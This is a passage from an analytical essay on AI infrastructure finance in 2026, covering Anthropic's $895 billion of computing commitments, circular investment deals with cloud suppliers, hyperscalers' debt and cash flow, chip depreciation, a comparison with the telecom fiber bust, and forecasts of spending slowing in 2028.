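A more serious difficulty is that many of the orders come from AI developers, who may be racing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The SpaceX contract is worth at most $45 billion, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*, so Anthropic's promises to the other three companies equal about a fifth of their combined backlog. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. About four-fifths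 of its computing bill therefore went toward future models, even though Amazon can truthfully describe Anthropic as a customer with a signed order.

### Telling demand from racing

A company building to meet demand and a company racing its rivals should respond in opposite ways to a rival's announcement. Suppose customers want 100 more units of computing than exist, and Alder announces that it will build 60. Its rival Birch needs to build only 40 if it is building for waiting customers, but will raise its plans if it is racing. Birch's response reveals its motive only if Birch doesn't also take the announcement as a sign that customers want more than it had thought.

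The timing of budget changes could also help show whether a company is following demand or its rivals. A company that follows demand should raise its budget after it signs new contracts and cut it when customers cancel, whatever its rivals do. One that follows its rivals should raise its budget after they announce increases, even if its own orders haven't changed. A fall in orders would be most informative, because only the company following its rivals would keep building, but orders haven't fallen since the boom began.

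The existing figures support different explanations for different companies' spending. Microsoft looks most like a company that follows demand. Its backlog grew by 73 percent in a year, according to *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (Scott, 2026), and its capital expenditure grew by 30 percent. Amazon's spending has grown three times as fast as its cloud revenue, which looks more like building ahead of rivals. But Amazon can't sell capacity before it exists, so its revenue would lag behind its spending even if every new data center already had a tenant.

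Customer demand explains Meta's spending least well. Meta builds mainly for its own products and has no comparable backlog, yet its capital expenditure rose by 80 percent. Advertisers' demand for better targeting, which AI partly meets, doesn't explain why Meta needs its own frontier model.

Prices suggest the shortage is real. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors computing under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under its long-term ones. If cloud companies had built too much, they would be renting out the surplus cheaply. However, developers racing each other can cause a shortage just as ordinary customers can. Demand is probably enough to explain most of what cloud companies build, but some of that demand exists only because developers are competing to build the next model.

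### How spending pays for more spending

Spending can also feed itself through the financial markets:

1. Investors give a developer money.
2. The developer spends it on computing from a cloud company, which buys more chips.
3. The cloud company and the chip maker report higher sales, and the developer sells a better model.
4. Investors decide that all three companies are worth more.
5. Each company can raise its next round of money more cheaply.

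Raising money more cheaply means that the owners give up less of the company. If Alder is worth $100 billion and raises $10 billion by selling new shares, the new investors get 9.1 percent of it. If it is worth $400 billion, they get 2.4 percent. Spending reinforces itself in this way even without a rival, although the effect fades if each extra dollar spent attracts less than a dollar of new money.

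Money returns to an investor most directly when the investor is also the supplier. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones, on top of an earlier $8 billion. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital. Amazon's investments could therefore cover about a third of that spending.

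Such a deal makes the supplier's accounts look better before anyone knows whether the investment was good. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion, Anthropic spends all of it on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon earns its usual cloud margin of 38.7 percent. Amazon reports $5 billion of sales and $1.9 billion of profit, but in effect it has swapped computing that cost it $3.1 billion for shares in Anthropic. If the shares become worthless, Amazon writes off $5 billion, and its overall loss is $3.1 billion after counting the earlier profit.

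*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that these deals removed a normal check on spending. An ordinary investor wants a startup to keep its computing bill down, but a cloud company profits from that bill. By February 2026, Amazon valued its $8 billion stake in Anthropic at $60.6 billion, using internal valuation models because the shares had no market price. Grogan expected the arrangement to collapse.

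Anthropic's accounts don't support the idea that it depended on circular financing to survive. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than the $12.1 billion it spent on serving customers and on research computing. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. The deal with Amazon is also modest for Amazon, since an average of $10 billion a year would be about 5 percent of its current cloud revenue.

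Circular investment has since spread to other suppliers. The memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined a funding round for Anthropic that also included $15 billion from cloud companies, according to an announcement on the website of GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. A supplier that owns a stake in a customer has some reason to serve it first during a shortage, so these investments may secure scarce parts as well as raise money.

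### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic updated the prospectus for its stock market listing. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the previous three months and $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Operating expenses rose faster than revenue between the second and third quarters, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, and an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed this mainly to the high price of short-term computing.

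Of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter, $21.9 billion was an accounting expense that used no cash. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When Anthropic becomes more valuable, so do the shares it may have to hand over, and accounting rules count that increase as an expense. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year, including $94 billion from the same cause.

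The commitments matter more for future spending. The table uses the breakdown in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

| Commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Total | 895.4 |
| Due by the end of 2030 | about 447.5 |
| Due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026 | 69.8 |
| Due from 2031 to 2045 | about 448 |
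| Contracts in the total that allow an exit or still depend on conditions | about 213.8 |
| Estimated further payments outside the total | 150–175 |

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If sales stopped growing, the payments due in the next 12 months would take all of it. Anthropic could still pay, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit even before its listing. After those 12 months, the payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. To spend no more than half of its revenue on them, Anthropic would need sales of about $230 billion a year, more than three times the current rate. That is plausible for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but Anthropic would probably fall short if growth slowed for long.

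Anthropic's customers have made no such promises. Services that charge by use brought in 79 percent of the company's revenue in the first nine months, and many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. As of June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion in contracted sales still to deliver. It is now offering lower prices to companies that sign multiyear contracts with a minimum payment.

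A fixed computing bill turns a small fall in sales into a large fall in profit. Suppose Alder has sales of $100 billion, pays $70 billion for computing and has $20 billion of other costs, which leaves a profit of $10 billion. If its sales fall by 20 percent and it can cut its computing in proportion, it still makes a profit of $4 billion. If it has promised to pay the full $70 billion, it loses $10 billion.

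Because Alder's bill is fixed, using less computing would save it almost nothing, so it has reason to fill the capacity by cutting prices or training a larger model. A contract signed in 2026 can therefore keep a developer spending in 2030 even if the rivalry that led to it has faded. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

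Some of the commitments are less binding than they look. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, notes that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Anthropic is therefore bound to pay less than $4 billion of a contract worth up to $45 billion. But its third-quarter loss came largely from the high cost of renting capacity at short notice. It plans to replace that capacity with long-term contracts, which will lower its costs but make them harder to cut.

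### Falling cash flow and rising debt

Free cash flow is the cash that a company's business brings in, minus its capital expenditure. A company whose business produces $150 billion a year can spend $130 billion on data centers and have $20 billion left. If it raises that spending to $200 billion, it has to find another $50 billion by borrowing, selling shares or using its savings.

*AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029. The pressure varies by company. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash flow was well above expectations in October, while some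 rivals were relying more on outside money.

Borrowing has grown quickly as a result. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank of England estimates the same kind of companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, more than twice as much as last year and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank also put the six companies' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment as well as debt. The total isn't a forecast of losses, because it is the amount the companies could have to pay and much of it would buy something useful.

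In its *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), the Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one place is becoming more likely to spread. For example, capefearadvisors describes a deal in which a separate company bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has about $35 billion of debt, and the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of it. If Anthropic couldn't pay its rent, Broadcom might have to repay the lenders, although it neither owns nor uses the chips. An investor would have to read several companies' accounts to discover the connection.

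The Bank found that stress had spread little between markets so far, and that Britain's financial system had been resilient. It also said the boom could slow itself, because AI companies need so much money that they may be pushing up interest rates around the world. A rise from 5 to 7 percent adds $6 billion a year to the interest on $300 billion of debt.

JPMorgan thinks the bond market is close to its limit. It expects AI companies to raise $450 billion from highly rated bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, according to 环球网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026). Over five years, the industry would also need $2.9 trillion in non-debt funding, mostly from its own cash flow. The forecast therefore depends on AI earning enough to pay for much of its own expansion.

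### When share prices fall

Falling share prices reverse the financial loop. Raising new money becomes more expensive, and the companies that depend on it have to spend less.

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Anthropic listed during this decline, selling its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). The sale totalled $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Slide 12% as AI Stock Rout Spreads Across Global Markets* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026) reports that investors had hoped the listing would revive the industry's shares. But the price slipped below $83 five days after trading began, according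 to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026).

Anthropic had its money by then, so the fall did it little immediate harm. OpenAI is more exposed. Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*, reports that it uses far more cash than it earns, had trouble completing its last fundraising, and has put off its own listing, probably until 2027. Google and Microsoft can pay for most of their spending from profits, so a fall in their share prices puts less pressure on their budgets. If money becomes scarce, developers without another business will probably have to limit their spending first, even if they have the best models.

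### Power, memory and packaging

However much companies spend, they can't add data centers faster than suppliers can build and connect them. An AI data center needs a building, electricity, processors, memory, and packaging, the step in which a factory joins the processors and memory into one unit. The scarcest of these sets the limit. If the industry has enough processors for 10 gigawatts of data centers, packaging for 8 and electricity for 6, it can run only 6 gigawatts, and the remaining chips lose value in storage.

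In the spring, power was the cloud companies' main constraint, according to S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026). The report puts the capital cost of a 1-gigawatt data center at $25–30 billion, about half of what Meta's executives quote. S&P's estimate dates from September 2025 and leaves out some custom chips. In November the International Energy Agency also cited delays in connecting to the grid and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment as constraints, according to Asianet Newsable.

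Forecasts of spending on data centers are hard to reconcile with forecasts of their electricity use. JPMorgan expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data centers between 2027 and 2031. If they averaged 60 percent of full power, they would use about 790 terawatt-hours a year. The International Energy Agency projection cited in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* has data centers' consumption growing by only about 465 terawatt-hours, from 485 in 2025 to 950 in 2030. The periods differ slightly, but either the industry will build less than JPMorgan expects or power companies will have to supply more electricity than the agency projects.

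Physical limits restrain building more reliably than spending, because companies can still bid up the price of chips when the supply is fixed. Capital expenditure could therefore keep rising after growth in computing power had slowed.

### How long chips keep their value

If companies overestimate how long their chips will stay useful, they record too little depreciation each year. They then overstate current profits and have to pay to replace the chips sooner than they assumed in their accounts.

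*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) argues that this is happening. It estimates that AI chips are useful for one to three years, while companies assume five or six. It cites an unnamed Google engineer's claim that heavily used chips physically last one to two years, or three at most. It also points to competition from newer chips. Nvidia's 2024 generation ran finished models four to five times as fast as its 2022 generation, so producing the same text on the older chips cost about five times as much.

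The effect on reported profit is large. Suppose Alder buys $60 billion of chips that bring in $25 billion a year after running costs.

| Assumed life | Yearly charge for the chips | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Six years | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Three years | $20 billion | $5 billion |
| Two years | $30 billion | a loss of $5 billion |

The consulting firm Bain had estimated that by 2030 AI companies would earn $800 billion a year less than they need to pay for their investments. Using the shorter lifetimes, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* raises this shortfall to over $1.5 trillion. Inflated profits could also strengthen the financial loop, because they make it easier to raise money and to win customers with low prices.

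But an old chip can still earn money after a better one is released. While computing is scarce, customers will rent old chips because they can't get enough new ones, and the owner should keep a chip running as long as the rent exceeds the cost of power and maintenance. Anthropic's expensive short-term contracts suggest that rents are still high. One engineer's anonymous estimate is also weak evidence about physical failure. Assuming a useful life of five or six years is therefore reasonable if the shortage lasts. If it ends, chips will lose value just as their owners' other income falls, which is especially dangerous for a company with large debts.

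### Who kept the telecom networks

In the late 1990s, telecom companies built far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. They had heard that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was roughly doubling each year. That was not nearly enough to fill the cables, and the price of carrying data collapsed.

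Circular financing made the crash worse. Equipment makers had lent telecom companies billions of dollars to buy their equipment, and the sales looked like real demand until the borrowers failed. The equipment makers then lost both their customers and the money they had lent. Investors stopped lending to the telecom companies, many of which needed new loans to repay old ones. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 and WorldCom in July.

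New owners bought the cables at very low prices. A Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, bought 61.5 percent of Global Crossing for $250 million, which put the whole company's value at about $400 million. Global Crossing had listed $22.4 billion of assets in its bankruptcy filing. Fiber lasts for decades, so the new owners could sell capacity cheaply and still make money, and the networks mostly benefited others rather than the companies that had first paid to build them.

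The largest spenders on AI, unlike those in telecom, have very profitable older businesses. Computing is also scarce, whereas most of the new telecom fiber lay unused. But AI developers also depend on forecasts of very fast growth, and a company can go bankrupt if demand grows more slowly than forecast.

After a crash in AI, the buildings and power connections would keep their value better than the chips. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* concludes that cheap leftover equipment wouldn't help new companies enter the market as old fiber did, so today's leaders might keep their positions even if their investments failed. That conclusion may go too far, because a chip that does a fifth of the work of a new one is still a bargain at a tenth of the price if electricity is cheap. A newcomer could use such chips for a year or two to sell access to open-weight models, though probably not to train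 a frontier model.

### Forecasts for 2028

Several forecasters expect the boom to slow sharply or stop in 2028. The forecasts in the table come from 环球网's summary, except for S&P Global Ratings' forecast, which comes from Gibson, and Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2031, which *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* cites.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 and later |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | AI spending nearly doubles to $1.4 trillion | Growth close to zero by early 2028 |
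| Morgan Stanley | no figure | Cloud companies' spending grows 12% in 2028 |
| Capital Economics | no figure | AI investment falls about 10% in 2028 |
| S&P Global Ratings | no figure | Revenue speeds up and spending growth slows in 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | Largest companies' spending grows 50% to $1.2 trillion | AI spending reaches about $1.6 trillion in 2031 |
| Entext | Growth slows to about 25% | no figure |

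JPMorgan forecasts something closer to a plateau in data center spending than a crash. It expects the industry to spend $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, the same amount it forecasts for 2027 alone.

Goldman is the main dissenter because its long-term forecast shows spending still rising in 2031, to $1.6 trillion. But its other forecast puts spending at $1.2 trillion in 2027, and getting from there to $1.6 trillion would take growth of only about 7 percent a year. This comparison is rough because the two forecasts cover somewhat different spending. The forecasters therefore disagree less about whether growth will slow than about whether spending will then rise gently, stay level or fall.

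Spending can fall even when customers want more computing every year. Suppose the industry has 100 units of capacity and a fifth of it wears out each year. If customers want 50 percent more, companies must buy 70 units, 50 to expand and 20 to replace old equipment. If customers want only 20 percent more the following year, companies with 150 units must buy 30 to expand and 30 to replace old ones. Purchases fall from 70 to 60 although demand grows by 20 percent. Such a slowdown would hurt chip makers much more than the companies that rent out computing.

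Companies will often use money raised in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028, so a slowdown may appear in their fundraising before it appears in their capital expenditure. Two Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba has said it may lower its goal of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centers, and Tencent is considering how to get more out of what it spends on AI in 2028.
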